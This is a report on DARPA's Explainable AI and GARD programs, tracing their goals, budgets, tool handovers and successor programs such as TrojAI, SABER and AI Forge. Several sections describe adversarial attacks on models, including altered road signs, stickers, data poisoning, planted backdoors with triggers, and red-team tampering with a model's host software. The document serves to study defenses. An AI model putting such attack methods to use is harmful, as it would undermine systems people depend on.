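# Explainability and robustness research after DARPA's XAI and GARD programs ended

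## The two programs and what they had delivered when they ended

The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), part of the US Department of Defense, funds risky, long-range technical research. It ran two programs on whether people can rely on artificial intelligence. Explainable AI (XAI) ran from May 2017 to 2021, and its researchers built machine-learning systems meant to give users the reasons behind an output. Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception (GARD) dealt with deliberate attempts to fool such systems. DARPA announced it in February 2019 and closed it in 2024. Both programs fall under AI assurance, the work of producing evidence that an AI system will behave acceptably in use. Managers of both programs were still listing unsolved problems when the programs ended.

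Explainability means making a system's outputs understandable to the person who uses them. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2017), a set of program slides by XAI's first manager, David Gunning, illustrates this with a photograph of a cat. An ordinary image classifier returns the word "cat" and a probability of 0.93. An explainable one adds that the animal has fur, whiskers and claws, and shows the user a distinguishing feature in the picture. Interpretability, a related term, means finding out what happens inside a model and how it causes the outputs. An explanation that mentions whiskers might satisfy a user but misdescribe what the network computed.

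Adversarial robustness is a model's ability to keep working when someone deliberately tries to make it fail. The usual example is an altered stop sign. DARPA's *Defending Against Adversarial Artificial Intelligence* (2019) describes one that a self-driving car's model read as a 45 mph speed limit sign after a few visual alterations, though no human driver would have hesitated over it. Researchers use the term "adversarial example" for an input that someone has deliberately altered to make a model get it wrong.

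### How a DARPA program works

DARPA pays other organizations to do its research. Each program begins with a program manager, an official on a limited term who designs or runs it. Fisher (2021), in *Serving as a DARPA PM*, describes the process from her own time in the job. A new manager refines an idea by answering a standard list of questions written by George Heilmeier, the agency's director in the 1970s. They cover what the work is trying to do, who would care, what it will cost, how long it will take, and what the mid-term and final "exams" are. The manager then has thirty minutes to pitch the program to the agency's leaders and another thirty to answer their questions.

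If they approve, the manager writes a public call for proposals, known as a broad agency announcement, and picks the winners with a committee of government experts. The winners, which DARPA calls performers, are universities, companies or nonprofits under contract to do the program's research. During the program, the manager visits sites, runs meetings, drops approaches that aren't making progress, and looks for results that are ready for transition, the handover to an organization that will use or maintain them.

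DARPA's *Structured for innovation* calls these efforts "fixed-term programs" because their budget, goals and end date are set from the start. According to DARPA's *Our Research*, about 100 managers oversee roughly 250 programs, which last three to five years on average. When a program ends, the agency moves its resources to other priorities, and the managers and support teams have often left and can no longer answer questions about the work.

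DARPA's program managers also serve for a limited time. Fisher gives the limit as six years, and Bruce Draper, who ran GARD for most of its life, put it at five. DARPA's *Program Managers* says they typically serve less than five. On any of these figures, a manager can easily leave before a program ends. Fisher ran only the first half of her program on hard-to-hack software, which lasted four and a half years and cost $80 million. She thinks the turnover is healthy because it creates urgency and nobody stays long enough to build an empire. It also means that the official who best understands why a program took the shape it did may be back at a university when someone has to decide what to keep.

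### Explainable AI, 2017–2021

DARPA formulated XAI in 2015, according to the retrospective that Gunning, Eric Vorm, Jennifer Wang and Matt Turek published in *Applied AI Letters* in 2021. It issued the call for proposals, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, on August 10, 2016. The case for the program rested on how AI had changed. Early systems reasoned by logic over symbols that people could more or less read, so a program could print its inference steps as a rough explanation, but these systems were expensive and brittle. The machine-learning methods that replaced them worked far better but built their own internal representations, which nobody could read.

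DARPA described a tension between accuracy and explainability, with deep learning at one end and simple decision trees at the other. Gunning's chart of the trade-off is labeled "notional", so it shows the XAI program's working assumption rather than measurements. The agency wanted a portfolio of techniques along that curve for later developers to choose from.

XAI's intended user was an intelligence analyst deciding which of an algorithm's recommendations to pursue, or an operator deciding which missions to entrust to an autonomous vehicle. DARPA's *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) Frequently Asked Questions* (2016) describes this person as an expert in the subject at hand but not in AI. The program was not chiefly for engineers, who want a quite different kind of explanation when debugging a network.

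The call offered bidders three strategies, and left them free to propose something else:

- "Deep explanation" meant changing a deep network so that it learned more explainable features, or training a second network to put the first one's decisions into words.
- "Interpretable models" meant using methods with a readable structure to begin with, such as short lists of rules or models of cause and effect.
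- "Model induction" meant treating any finished model as a black box, probing it with inputs and fitting a simpler model to its behavior.

Eleven teams won contracts to build systems, each of which had to pair an explainable model with a user interface. Gunning (2017) and *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program* (Gunning and Aha, 2019) describe what the teams set out to do. In the table, "analytics" means picking out items of interest in images, video and text, and "autonomy" means explaining the choices of a simulated agent such as a drone or a game player.

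| Team and lead in 2019 | Approach to the model | What the user received | Test area |
|---|---|---|---|
| UC Berkeley (Trevor Darrell) | Deep networks, some with an explicit modular structure | Explanations taken from the model, or selected by reasoning about the user's beliefs | Both |
| Charles River Analytics (Brian Ruttenberg, Avi Pfeffer) | Experiments on a trained model, adding and removing concepts to find causes | A causal narrative | Both |
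| UCLA (Song-Chun Zhu) | Graphs of how scenes and tasks break into parts | A dialogue about parts, causes and goals | Both |
| Oregon State (Alan Fern) | Game agents with a second network that reduces each decision to a few features | A visual and verbal interface for acceptance testing | Autonomy |
| PARC (Mark Stefik) | A drone controller with a model of human cognition on top | Annotated mission maps in an agreed vocabulary | Autonomy |
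| Carnegie Mellon (Zico Kolter) | Explainable reinforcement learning (learning by trial and reward) | Descriptions of behavior, and the training data behind a choice | Autonomy |
| SRI International (Giedrius Burachas, Mohamed Amer) | Networks with attention mechanisms | Visual evidence with a written justification | Analytics |
| Raytheon BBN (William Ferguson) | Labels for what individual neurons respond to | Statements, highlighted regions, similar cases and rejected alternatives | Analytics |
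| UT Dallas (Vibhav Gogate) | Probabilistic logic models | A model the user could inspect and correct | Analytics |
| Texas A&M (Xia Hu) | Simple models trained to mimic deep ones | Heat maps and topic clusters | Analytics |
| Rutgers (Patrick Shafto) | A theory of teaching that selects examples | The few examples that best convey an inference | Analytics |

Most of these teams were consortia. Berkeley's included researchers from Boston University, the University of Amsterdam and the software company Kitware. The teams also changed during the contracts. Carnegie Mellon's lead, for example, was Geoff Gordon in Gunning's 2017 slides and Kolter by 2019.

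A twelfth team, under Robert Hoffman at the Florida Institute for Human and Machine Cognition, worked on the psychology of explanation. It reviewed what philosophers and psychologists knew about how people explain things to each other and used this to identify a series of effects to measure. An explanation may satisfy the user and improve the user's mental model of the system. A better mental model may improve performance on the task, and all of this may lead the user to trust the system as much as it deserves. Any of these steps can fail, so a user who likes an explanation may still make no better decisions with it.

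The Naval Research Laboratory was the independent evaluator. With Hoffman's team, it drew up a template in which people did the same task with full explanations, with partial ones, with none, and with a standard system that offered no explanations. Comparing these conditions can separate the effect of an explanation from the effect of the underlying model. Phase 1 was eighteen months of demonstrations leading up to a first round of formal evaluations in the fall of 2018. Phase 2 was to last thirty months and end with each team handing over documented source code, software libraries and toolkits, preferably under open-source terms.

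DARPA originally wanted the evaluator to set common test problems for Phase 2, and told bidders that it hoped to avoid a unique, tailored problem for every project. Gunning's slides of November 2017 still show a phase of "Comparative Evaluations" against common problems, with the game StarCraft II and a driving simulator among the candidates. In the schedule that Gunning and Aha published in 2019, the same thirty months are labeled "Government Evaluations", the phrase "common problems" is gone, and the developers choose the test problems together with the evaluator. The change is understandable, since a drone simulator and a set of cooking videos have little in common. But without common problems, a team could only show that its explanations helped on its own task, and nobody could tell from the results whether Rutgers's teaching examples worked better than Raytheon's four kinds of argument.

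The other loss was a computational model of explanation, software that would predict how well an explanation would work. DARPA had asked the psychology team to deliver it after 24 months and then check its predictions against the other teams' results every year. By 2019 the schedule listed only a "theoretical" model. According to the retrospective, computational models had proved "a bridge too far", and the team produced descriptive ones instead. Without such software, the only way to find out whether an explanation works is to run an experiment with people, which is slow and expensive.

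The program ended with a public collection of its software and papers, the Explainable AI Toolkit. The first remaining problem Gunning and his co-authors named was that measures of an explanation's effectiveness were not yet well established or easy for ordinary developers to apply. They also saw no universal solution, because different users need different explanations, much as a doctor explains a diagnosis differently to a colleague and to a patient. They thought systems that could adjust to the user automatically were well beyond the state of the art.

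Druce and colleagues, who worked on the Charles River system, support the managers here. In *Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, And Bad Mental Models* (2021), they concluded that explanations need to be closely tailored to their setting. They also found that many agents with high scores were so brittle that no explanation of them could be much use, since an interface can't explain an agent's strategy if the agent has no stable one.

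The retrospective also credits XAI with stimulating explanation research inside and outside the program. The people who designed and managed XAI wrote it, so its admissions of failure deserve more weight than this claim. Explanation research was also under way before XAI had funded any performers. DARPA's own call cites, as its example of model induction, a method that Marco Ribeiro, Sameer Singh and Carlos Guestrin had already published in 2016.

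### GARD, 2019–2024

DARPA published its call for the GARD program, *Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception (GARD)*, on February 12, 2019. It described a field in which researchers would build a defense against a known attack, others would find a way around it, and many had begun to suspect that attacking was easier than defending. The best defense then available was adversarial training, in which a model learns from inputs that an attacker has altered. This gave real protection against every attack that stayed within a chosen limit, such as a cap on how much each pixel may change, but it was slow and did not protect against attacks outside the limit. A sticker, for example, changes a few pixels a lot, so it can get past a defense built for faint changes across the whole picture.

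GARD was meant to produce defenses that held against broad classes of attack. The classes differed in what the attacker knew (everything about the model, only its answers to queries, or almost nothing) and in when the attack came. Some attacks alter the input to a finished model, while data poisoning corrupts the model earlier by tampering with its training data. DARPA wanted work on physical objects as well as digital files, and on sound or video as well as still images.

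The call split the research into two technical areas. One covered defenses, from mathematical theory to working algorithms. The other covered a testbed on which a government evaluator could try those defenses in realistic scenarios. DARPA barred any organization from winning contracts in both areas, so that nobody would evaluate their own work. DARPA planned 48 months of research in three phases, starting with a single sensor, then moving to several sensors, and then to mixed kinds of data with defenses that could adapt.

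There were numerical targets too, which XAI never had in this form. Write *N* for a model's accuracy with no attack and no defense, *P* for its accuracy under attack with no defense, *B* for its accuracy under attack with an existing defense, and *M* for its accuracy under attack with the new GARD defense. DARPA's two main scores were

*Defense figure of merit* = (*M* − *P*) / (*N* − *P*)

*Improvement over baseline* = (*M* − *P*) / (*B* − *P*)

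The first measure is the share of lost accuracy that a defense recovers, with 1 for a perfect defense. The second is the accuracy it recovers divided by the accuracy an existing defense recovers. Suppose an attack cuts a model's accuracy from 90 percent to 10, an existing defense raises it to 40, and a new one raises it to 58. The new defense scores 48/80, or 0.6, on the first measure and 48/30, or 1.6, on the second. It would have met the Phase 1 targets for images, which were 0.3 and 1.3, but missed the Phase 2 targets of 0.7 and 2.

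By Phase 3 the targets were 0.95 and 3 for images, and 0.95 and 100 for sound and video. The second score is the new defense's figure of merit divided by the existing defense's. A perfect defense has a figure of merit of 1, so DARPA could reach the target of 100 for sound and video only if the existing defense recovered less than one percent of the lost accuracy.

GARD's rules also limited what a good score could prove, because performers had to rely on published attacks. Inventing new attacks to advance their research was out of scope, although the testbed team could adapt published ones to new scenarios. Robustness researchers put more trust in adaptive attacks, which are designed with knowledge of the defense they target. A defense can do well against all previously published attacks and still fail against an adaptive one.

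At least three people represented GARD publicly in five years. Hava Siegelmann launched it and is listed as the contact in the call. She then left DARPA, unexpectedly according to her successor, Draper, who took over shortly before the work began. The U.S. Department of Defense's *GARD* (2022) still listed him as project lead in May 2022. By April 2024 another program manager, Alvaro Velasquez, was describing the program to the press.

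ClearanceJobs' *DARPA Deploys Cutting Edge Technology to Shield Military AI* (2024), the article that quotes Velasquez, dates GARD's announcement to January 2022, and other press reports repeat a 2022 start. This is about three years too late. The call itself predates 2022, as does Intel's announcement in April 2020 that it and Georgia Tech would lead a GARD team for four years (Intel, 2020). The mistake may come from a release of GARD software just before Christmas 2021, which a reader could easily take for the start of the program.

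That release was GARD's main public delivery while it was running. DARPA (2021) put out four things:

- Armory, a testbed from the contractor Two Six Technologies on which researchers could run known attacks against their defenses in a repeatable way.
- The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART), a library of attacks and defenses that predated GARD and that IBM was developing further with program money.
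- APRICOT, a dataset for testing object detectors against adversarial patches in the physical world.
- A self-study course from Google Research, built around defenses already known to be broken, on which researchers could practice finding the fault.

The year before the program closed, Draper said in the Open Source Initiative podcast interview *How to secure AI systems* that ART was meant for people who build AI systems. Armory was meant for test and evaluation, the Pentagon's term for checking a system before and during use. Among about fifteen partners, the universities had written most of the algorithms and companies had built most of the testing tools.

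In the same interview, Draper said he thought the practice of defending and evaluating models had improved, but a deep theoretical understanding was still a long way off. Cryptographers can relate the length of a key to the security it provides, and AI had no equivalent. He also did not expect any single defense to last forever. A theoretical foundation had been the first of GARD's three objectives in the 2019 call, so with a year left in the program, its manager regarded that objective as unmet.

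Turek, by then deputy director of the DARPA office that ran both programs, was more upbeat in March 2024. He called GARD's defenses state of the art and said that the Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office had received some of the tools, according to DefenseScoop's *DARPA transitions new technology to shield military AI systems from trickery* (2024). Neither man gave a figure to compare with the targets in the call. Calling the defenses state of the art was also a modest claim, since DARPA had said five years earlier that state-of-the-art defenses kept being defeated.

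### What counts as continuing

Draper hoped that by 2024 an international open-source community, organized by IBM and Two Six Technologies, would continue GARD's work without DARPA. That would require people to keep contributing. It is a more demanding goal than keeping the files online, which costs almost nothing, or having the papers cited, which can continue for decades after their authors lose interest.

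A stricter test is whether a line of work's research question, code or team still has funding. A question has continued if someone still pays researchers to work on the same problem. Code has continued if someone is paid to fix it and adapt it to new models; a repository that is available to download but that nobody maintains does not count. A team has continued if its core members still work together on the subject under new funding.

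A program's software, research questions and teams can each continue without the others. ART existed before GARD, and IBM could maintain it without any of GARD's university researchers. A professor might use a new grant to keep studying how to explain a drone's decisions, but abandon the prototype because the student who understood it has graduated. Or a whole team might stay together and switch to language models, leaving behind both its old question and its old code.

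Researchers had published work on explanation methods and adversarial attacks before DARPA funded XAI or GARD, and some of the later work would have happened without the programs. Passing the test therefore does not establish who deserves the credit.

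## Budgets, handovers and later government programs

By the stricter test, a research question has continued if someone still pays people to work on it. For DARPA programs, the evidence is in the budget justification books that the agency sends to Congress each year to support its funding request. Each book describes the programs, lists their planned tasks, and gives their funding for the previous year, the current year and the year of the request. These are US fiscal years, named for the year in which they end, so fiscal 2020 ran from October 2019 through September 2020.

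### What XAI cost

XAI first appears as a separate program in DARPA's *Exhibit R-2A, RDT&E Project Justification* (2017). RDT&E stands for research, development, test and evaluation. The budget figures continue in DARPA's *Exhibit R-2A, RDT&E Project Justification* (2018) and *Exhibit R-2, RDT&E Budget Item Justification* (2019). Amounts are in millions of dollars.

| Fiscal year | Book of May 2017 | Book of February 2018 | Book of March 2019 |
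|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 11.000 | 11.090 | – |
| 2018 | 23.840 (request) | 18.446 | 17.446 |
| 2019 | – | 22.000 (request) | 18.830 |
| 2020 | – | – | 26.050 (request) |

XAI's budget for fiscal 2017 through 2019 totaled about $47 million, based on the latest figure for each year. The 2020 request would bring the total to $73 million, and the program continued into 2021.

The $73 million is probably too high for those four years, because XAI had received less than DARPA requested in earlier years. DARPA requested $23.8 million for fiscal 2018, and the program received $17.4 million, 27 percent less. For fiscal 2019 the drop was 14 percent. The same percentage cuts would have reduced the 2020 request to between $19 million and $22 million.

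XAI's budget grew more slowly than that of the larger DARPA project it belonged to. DARPA's March 2019 budget book listed XAI under a project called Artificial Intelligence and Human-Machine Symbiosis, which had $69 million in fiscal 2018 and for which DARPA requested $161 million in fiscal 2020. XAI's share would have fallen from a quarter to a sixth, even though the request for XAI was its largest yet. DARPA attributed the project's growth to new AI programs. The agency was therefore putting most of its new AI money into other programs while the XAI teams were still building their second round of prototypes.

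The lists of planned tasks are less reliable than the figures. In February 2018 DARPA planned to deliver a computational model of explanation during fiscal 2019 and to demonstrate that it could predict how well the teams' explanations would work. A year later it planned to refine this model and then, in fiscal 2020, to improve the model's predictions. The psychology team ultimately produced only descriptive models, although someone reading only the budget books would conclude that the software existed.

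The lists do help to date the end of DARPA's plan for common test problems in XAI. In the February 2018 budget book, DARPA still planned to define "a set of common test problems" for fiscal 2019. The March 2019 book omits the word "common" and describes testing the initial prototypes on problems that their own developers selected. DARPA therefore gave up the idea, or at least stopped promising it to Congress, in the thirteen months between the two books. In the March 2019 book, DARPA still promised "government-selected" problems for fiscal 2020, although under the schedule that Gunning and Aha published in 2019, the developers and the evaluator were to choose them together.

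### Work that left XAI early

Some of the work in XAI's budget line moved to other programs long before XAI ended. In May 2017 DARPA listed six tasks under XAI for fiscal 2018. Half of them were prototypes of explainable systems, one for each of the three strategies in the call. The rest had little to do with explanation:

- combining AI with robust control techniques, so that autonomous machines would behave predictably in uncertain and hostile surroundings
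- building representations grounded in perception, so that machines could reason about the physical world with common sense
- finding quantitative ways to put together teams of people and machines with complementary abilities.

Nine months later these tasks had disappeared from the XAI entry. The first task resembles the aim of Assured Autonomy, a new program with $14.7 million for fiscal 2018, which DARPA described as "an outgrowth from the Explainable Artificial Intelligence program". The other two tasks reappear in almost the same words under Human-Machine Symbiosis, for which DARPA requested $5.1 million in fiscal 2019. Moving these tasks probably explains part of the fall in XAI's 2018 budget between the two books, though DARPA did not give a reason.

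By March 2019, DARPA was requesting $25.6 million for Assured Autonomy in fiscal 2020, about half a million less than for XAI. DARPA traced the program's origin to XAI, but Assured Autonomy's researchers worked on formal verification, simulation-based testing and other ways to guarantee that a learning system stays within safety limits as its surroundings change. None of these methods requires a user to understand why the system acted as it did. Assured Autonomy therefore added to the funding for AI assurance but did not continue XAI's research on explainability.

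DARPA noted in the May 2017 book that XAI had previously been called Understanding Machine Intelligence, so a search for "explainable" in earlier budget plans could miss it. A search for a closed program's terms could also miss later work, which may continue under a heading that no longer uses them.

### GARD's last budget and the handover

GARD's funding is harder to trace in the budget. DARPA published its call for proposals in February 2019, a month before the fiscal 2020 request came out, but GARD is not among the eight programs listed under the Artificial Intelligence and Human-Machine Symbiosis project. Those eight account for the project's full $161 million, so GARD's early money must have come from another part of the budget. DARPA does split related work across headings, so a single budget line doesn't always show a program's full cost. Human-Machine Symbiosis, for example, had a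 companion effort in basic research under a separate heading.

The Pentagon requested $10 million for GARD in fiscal 2024 and nothing for fiscal 2025, DefenseScoop reported from the budget justification books. DARPA planned to use fiscal 2024 to move GARD's results to other parts of the Defense Department while the research wound down. The program had a set term, so the zero request for 2025 reflected its planned end rather than a decision to abandon the subject. For fiscal 2025, the White House also requested an additional $310 million for AI Forward, a DARPA initiative to develop trustworthy AI. AI Forward covers many kinds of research, and the total doesn't show how much went to work on adversarial attacks.

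The main recipient inside the Pentagon was the Chief Digital and AI Office (CDAO), which the department formed in 2022 to speed up AI adoption. DARPA's Turek called the CDAO a natural partner because DARPA works early in the research pipeline and the CDAO can offer shared resources to the whole department. The CDAO could also adapt GARD's open-source tools to military needs.

The CDAO, whose job was to spread AI tools across the department, did not exist when XAI closed in 2021, so XAI's managers had to leave their software in a public collection. GARD could direct its last year of work toward the new office. Tools from both programs later reached the CDAO's Joint AI Test Infrastructure Capability (JATIC), which supplies software for testing and evaluating AI models. The tools are well suited to that work. A tester can use a saliency map, a picture of which parts of an input mattered most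 to a model's output, to check whether a detector is responding to a tank or to the road beside it, while an operator in the field may have no time to look at one.

The extent of the handover is difficult to judge from what officials said. Turek did not name the tools the CDAO had received or say who in the department was running them. He said the CDAO "might enable" wider use. DARPA can truthfully report a transition once another office has accepted the software, even if no one there tests a model with it.

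JATIC's future became less certain when the Pentagon reorganized the CDAO in 2025 and adopted a new AI strategy in January 2026. The CDAO survived both changes, and in August 2026 GovSignals' *About AI Forge*, the public site of a later DARPA program, listed the office among its government sponsors. This is only weak evidence about JATIC, since an office can sponsor new research while cutting back a software program it already runs. A budget line for JATIC in fiscal 2026 or 2027 would settle whether the Pentagon still pays for it.

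### TrojAI, AIQ and SABER

Three narrower programs overlap with GARD's questions. One of them, TrojAI, belongs to the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), the research agency of the US intelligence community. It deals with backdoors, hidden behaviors that an attacker plants in a model, often through data poisoning, and that a particular trigger later sets off. IARPA started TrojAI while GARD was running, so it can't count as a renewal of GARD's work after 2024, but it does show that a second agency thought a related problem worth funding at the time.

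Before GARD closed, DARPA had already issued its call for a new program, *Artificial Intelligence Quantified* (AIQ, 2024), which was out by June 4, 2024, the date of the call's first amendment. AIQ is about mathematical ways to measure what an AI system can do and to guarantee its performance. This is close to the theoretical foundation that Draper thought GARD was still missing the year before. AIQ is broader, though, and a guarantee about performance under ordinary conditions would count as progress for the program but might not help at all against an attacker.

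SABER (Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness) is the closest successor to GARD's work on evaluation. Its manager, Lieutenant Colonel Nathaniel Bastian, held a day for prospective bidders on March 12, 2025, according to his *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (2025). The plan involves a red team, a group that attacks a system to find its weaknesses before an enemy does.

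The rules for this red team are much looser than GARD's were. GARD's researchers mostly attacked the model itself, by altering its inputs or training data. DARPA told bidders in *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025) that tampering with the environment in which a model runs was a valid attack. The red team could also exploit the host software or the pipeline that delivers the model, as long as this affected the AI. A defense that keeps stickers from changing an image classifier's output does not stop an attacker from replacing that output on its way to the operator's screen.

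DARPA told bidders that SABER's focus was on discriminative AI, meaning models that sort or detect things rather than produce text or images. GARD's defenses had mostly protected the same kind of model. By 2025 chatbots and software agents were drawing most of the attention in AI, so this focus suggests that DARPA still saw more work to do on the older systems that the military had begun to field.

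DARPA's Information Innovation Office issued all four calls, for XAI, GARD, AIQ and SABER, even as managers left and programs ended. It published the SABER call about a year after the Pentagon left GARD out of its 2025 budget request. Neither AIQ nor SABER continued XAI's work on making a system's reasons clear to its user.

### AI Forge

The later program closest to both XAI and GARD is AI Forge, which DARPA and the National Science Foundation (NSF) announced in June 2026. It began with a line in the White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025, which called for DARPA to lead a development program "to advance AI interpretability, AI control systems, and adversarial robustness". DARPA was to work with the NSF and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the government's standards institute. DARPA's *AI Forge*, a report for university teams, quotes the line and sets out fifteen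 research challenges, five on each of these subjects.

DARPA argues for public funding on the grounds that military and intelligence users need things that commercial customers will not pay for soon, such as AI that meets strict certification standards or works faster than people can supervise. The agency wrote that this leaves the problems "underfunded and under-explored". It also hopes that AI companies will invest once university researchers have reduced the risk. Eight leading AI companies and the chief AI officers of more than fifteen defense and intelligence agencies attended the January 2026 workshop that helped choose the challenges.

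XAI and GARD each signed up teams at the start and kept them, with some changes, for about four years. AI Forge gives out short awards through a standing forum of universities, companies and government offices. Riverside Research, the nonprofit that runs the forum, posts a call to member universities. A governing council picks the teams to present at a "Pitch Day" and then the winners, who work for twelve months and demonstrate their results to the council. GovSignals, which operates the forum's website, expects new calls about every six months, and DARPA plans to revise the list of challenges just as often.

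AI Forge projects were announced at $750,000 to $3 million or more, but the first round capped them at $1.5 million, including overhead. That is about what XAI spent per team in a year. XAI's fiscal 2019 budget of $18.8 million, divided among its twelve teams, comes to $1.6 million each, before subtracting the cost of the independent evaluator. AI Forge's cap also excludes cloud computing and access to models, which the program provides separately. But XAI gave its teams four years, and AI Forge's one year is short for a doctoral student or for an experiment that needs a working prototype before it can recruit users.

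AI Forge may suit the universities from the earlier programs better than the companies. All seven universities that led XAI teams are on GovSignals' list of participants, and so is Georgia Tech, which led a GARD team with Intel. Charles River Analytics, PARC, SRI and Raytheon BBN also led XAI teams, but only US universities and military academies can apply to AI Forge. A company can join a university's project as a partner if Riverside Research approves. National laboratories and nonacademic federal agencies can't take part in the projects, which rules out the Naval Research Laboratory, XAI's evaluator.

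A university's place on the AI Forge list doesn't show that a research team there has stayed together. Each university may submit only one proposal per round, on one challenge, so a professor who worked on XAI would first have to win an internal contest. Membership also takes little effort. DARPA received nearly 130 responses when it asked universities about their interest in AI Forge, and the forum's website lists 129 participating institutions, so the list may contain little more than the universities that answered.

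In late August 2026 the website listed those 129 institutions but no open challenges, active projects or published outcomes. Its answers to applicants refer to the first round's budget cap in the past tense, so the first call had probably closed and the council was still choosing among the bids. The government had returned to these questions and invited researchers to bid, but AI Forge was not yet funding a project to answer them.

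Under AI Forge's rules, teams should release their results under a permissive open-source license, preferably Apache 2.0, so that anyone can use and change the software. This addresses a weakness of earlier handovers, since open-source terms were only a stated preference under XAI. But the published steps of an AI Forge project end with the demonstration and do not include assigning anyone to maintain the software after month twelve.

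### Old and new questions

Several of AI Forge's fifteen challenges are recognizable from the calls for XAI and GARD. The table leaves out the AI control thrust.

| Problem | XAI or GARD | AI Forge |
|---|---|---|
| Why did the system do that? | XAI: explain a recommendation, or the choices of a simulated agent | Reconstruct how an agent set goals, planned, used tools and updated its memory |
| When will it fail? | XAI: help the user to tell when a system succeeds and when it fails | Find the internal mechanisms behind a decision and predict how they behave under stress |
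| Explaining a closed model | XAI: probe it with inputs and fit a simpler model | Trace a failure to its cause many steps earlier in a long interaction |
| Is the explanation any good? | XAI: compare users who have explanations with users who don't | Use benchmarks based on real missions, and check automated explanations continuously |
| Defending against unfamiliar attacks | GARD: defenses that hold against broad classes of attack | Defenses that adjust to an AI attacker as it probes and learns |
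| Poisoned training data | GARD: defend models against tampering before or during training | Assume that some of the data is bad and limit the harm it can do |
| Measuring robustness | GARD: a shared testbed with published attacks and numerical targets | Common measures under adaptive attack, good enough for certification |

The main change in XAI's subject is in what needs explaining. Gunning's November 2017 slides, which DARPA published, list questions a user should be able to answer, including "Why did you do that?" and "Why not something else?" In 2017, "that" was usually one output, such as a label on a photograph or a single move in a game. DARPA now asks why a system took a sequence of actions. An agent that deletes the wrong file on its fortieth step may have misread an instruction on its third, and a heat map of the fortieth step would not reveal this.

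DARPA also uses the word "interpretability" more broadly than most researchers. It defines the subject as making the behavior, decisions and impacts of AI systems understandable to humans, which is close to what it called explainability in 2016. The first challenge is to find which internal mechanisms cause a decision, which is interpretability in the narrower sense. Other challenges involve treating the model as closed, or producing explanations suited to each user's role. The government has therefore moved less far from XAI's question than the change of title from "explainable" to "interpretable" suggests.

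The interest in causes also goes back at least to XAI, when Charles River's team added and removed concepts inside a trained model to see what changed. DARPA now wants such methods to work on far larger models and to give operators predictions they can test. It criticizes many current methods for offering only correlations, such as "this feature mattered". The same criticism applies to many of the saliency methods that researchers developed while XAI was running.

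XAI compared users with and without explanations. The interpretability challenges have no close equivalent. DARPA now says researchers must measure their methods with "rigorous, mission-relevant benchmarks", but does not ask for such a comparison. The report warns that automated explanations can be fluent and wrong, and can lead people to trust a system too much. Checking an explanation against the model's internals can reveal errors, but finding out whether people trust the system too much requires an experiment with users. A project team could propose one, although it would have to fit within twelve months.

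DARPA's wording on robustness has changed less. When it launched GARD in 2019, DARPA said existing defenses protected against "specific, pre-defined adversarial attacks" and failed against others. In the justification book for GARD's last funded year, it still called current defenses "brittle due to a focus on individual attack methods", and blamed weak testing as well. In 2026 the agency wanted to get beyond "static, model-centric defenses" and "ad-hoc evaluations". This repeated complaint fits Draper's view that no defense would last forever, but an agency making the case for a new program also has reason to say the problem remains unsolved.

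On data poisoning, DARPA now considers it probably impossible to guarantee the integrity of training data gathered from the whole internet, and notes that a small, constant number of altered files can be enough to plant a backdoor. So it asks for training methods that limit the influence of any suspect part of the data, and for tests that detect a backdoor's effects even when nobody can find the files that caused it.

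GARD's call classified attackers by what they knew about the model. AI Forge adds attackers that are themselves AI systems, able to send thousands of probes a second and change tactics according to the replies. AI Forge's robustness challenges do not include the physical objects that featured heavily in GARD, such as stickers and altered road signs. SABER is the more direct successor to GARD's work on the detectors that those objects fool.

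Four of the ten challenges go well beyond the earlier calls:

- automating the production of explanations, so that experts do not have to analyze each model by hand
- evaluating AI systems for scientific discovery when they know more than the people checking them
- protecting groups of cooperating agents when an attacker has taken over some of them
- securing systems that keep learning from new data after deployment, since an attacker can poison them slowly.

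None of this establishes that AI Forge grew out of XAI or GARD. DARPA says the challenges came from the January workshop, the AI Action Plan and conversations with the plan's authors, and the report mentions neither earlier program. The officials involved may well have known about both, but anyone deploying AI in a war would ask the same questions.

The new report, AI Forge, improves on GARD's approach to measurement by calling for uniform measures of performance under adaptive attack, whereas GARD accepted tests against published attacks. It also calls for results credible enough for the officials who decide whether a system may be used.

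## Software records: which tools are still maintained and used

A budget book can show that the Pentagon paid for a tool's handover, but not whether anyone kept fixing the code. For open-source software, much of this information is public. Programmers keep the code in an online repository, which records the date and author of each saved change, or commit. They also publish numbered releases for others to install, and package indexes count the downloads.

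XAI and GARD left three main tools with records of maintenance and use: the Explainable AI Toolkit (XAITK), the Armory testbed and the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART). A fourth tool, HEART, is a subset of ART that IBM adapted for Pentagon testers. Most figures in the table come from websites that track open-source packages: Ecosyste.ms for Armory, pepy.tech's *adversarial-robustness-toolbox* for ART, and DepScope's *xaitk-saliency* and *heart-library* for XAITK and HEART. Armory has two rows because its maker replaced the original with a new version.

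| Tool | Origin | Who paid | Latest release | Last known change to the code | Downloads | Maintainer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XAITK's saliency package | Kitware, 2021, from XAI results | DARPA (awards of 2017 and 2021), then the CDAO from 2023 | 0.14.2, February 10, 2026 | February 10, 2026 | 377 in a week, early May 2026 | Kitware |
| Armory, original | Two Six Technologies, 2019 | DARPA, through GARD | 0.19.2, no later than January 2024 | January 19, 2024 | 227 in a month, about August 2025 | None |
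| Armory, successor (armory-library) | Copied from the original, 2023 | The CDAO, through an Army contract of 2023 | 24.6.1, June 26, 2024 | July 14, 2025 | 61 in a month, August 2025; 3 in a week, about May 1, 2026 | Two Six Technologies |
| ART | IBM, 2018 | IBM, with DARPA money during GARD | 1.20.1, July 7, 2025 | December 12, 2025 | 27,716 in 30 days, to June 20, 2026 | Linux Foundation project, led by IBM |
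| HEART | IBM, 2024, from ART | The CDAO, under a contract of 2023 | 0.7.0, October 3, 2025 | October 3, 2025 | 134 in a week, late April 2026 | IBM |

### XAITK shrank to one package

Kitware, a software company in New York State that had belonged to Berkeley's XAI team, assembled XAITK as the program was ending. *XAITK* (Hu, Tunison and colleagues, 2021) describes a website with the XAI teams' code, data and papers, and two software frameworks, one for analytics and one for autonomy, that let programmers plug in algorithms from different teams. Kitware wanted to gather four years of results in one public place and to find companies and government offices that would use them.

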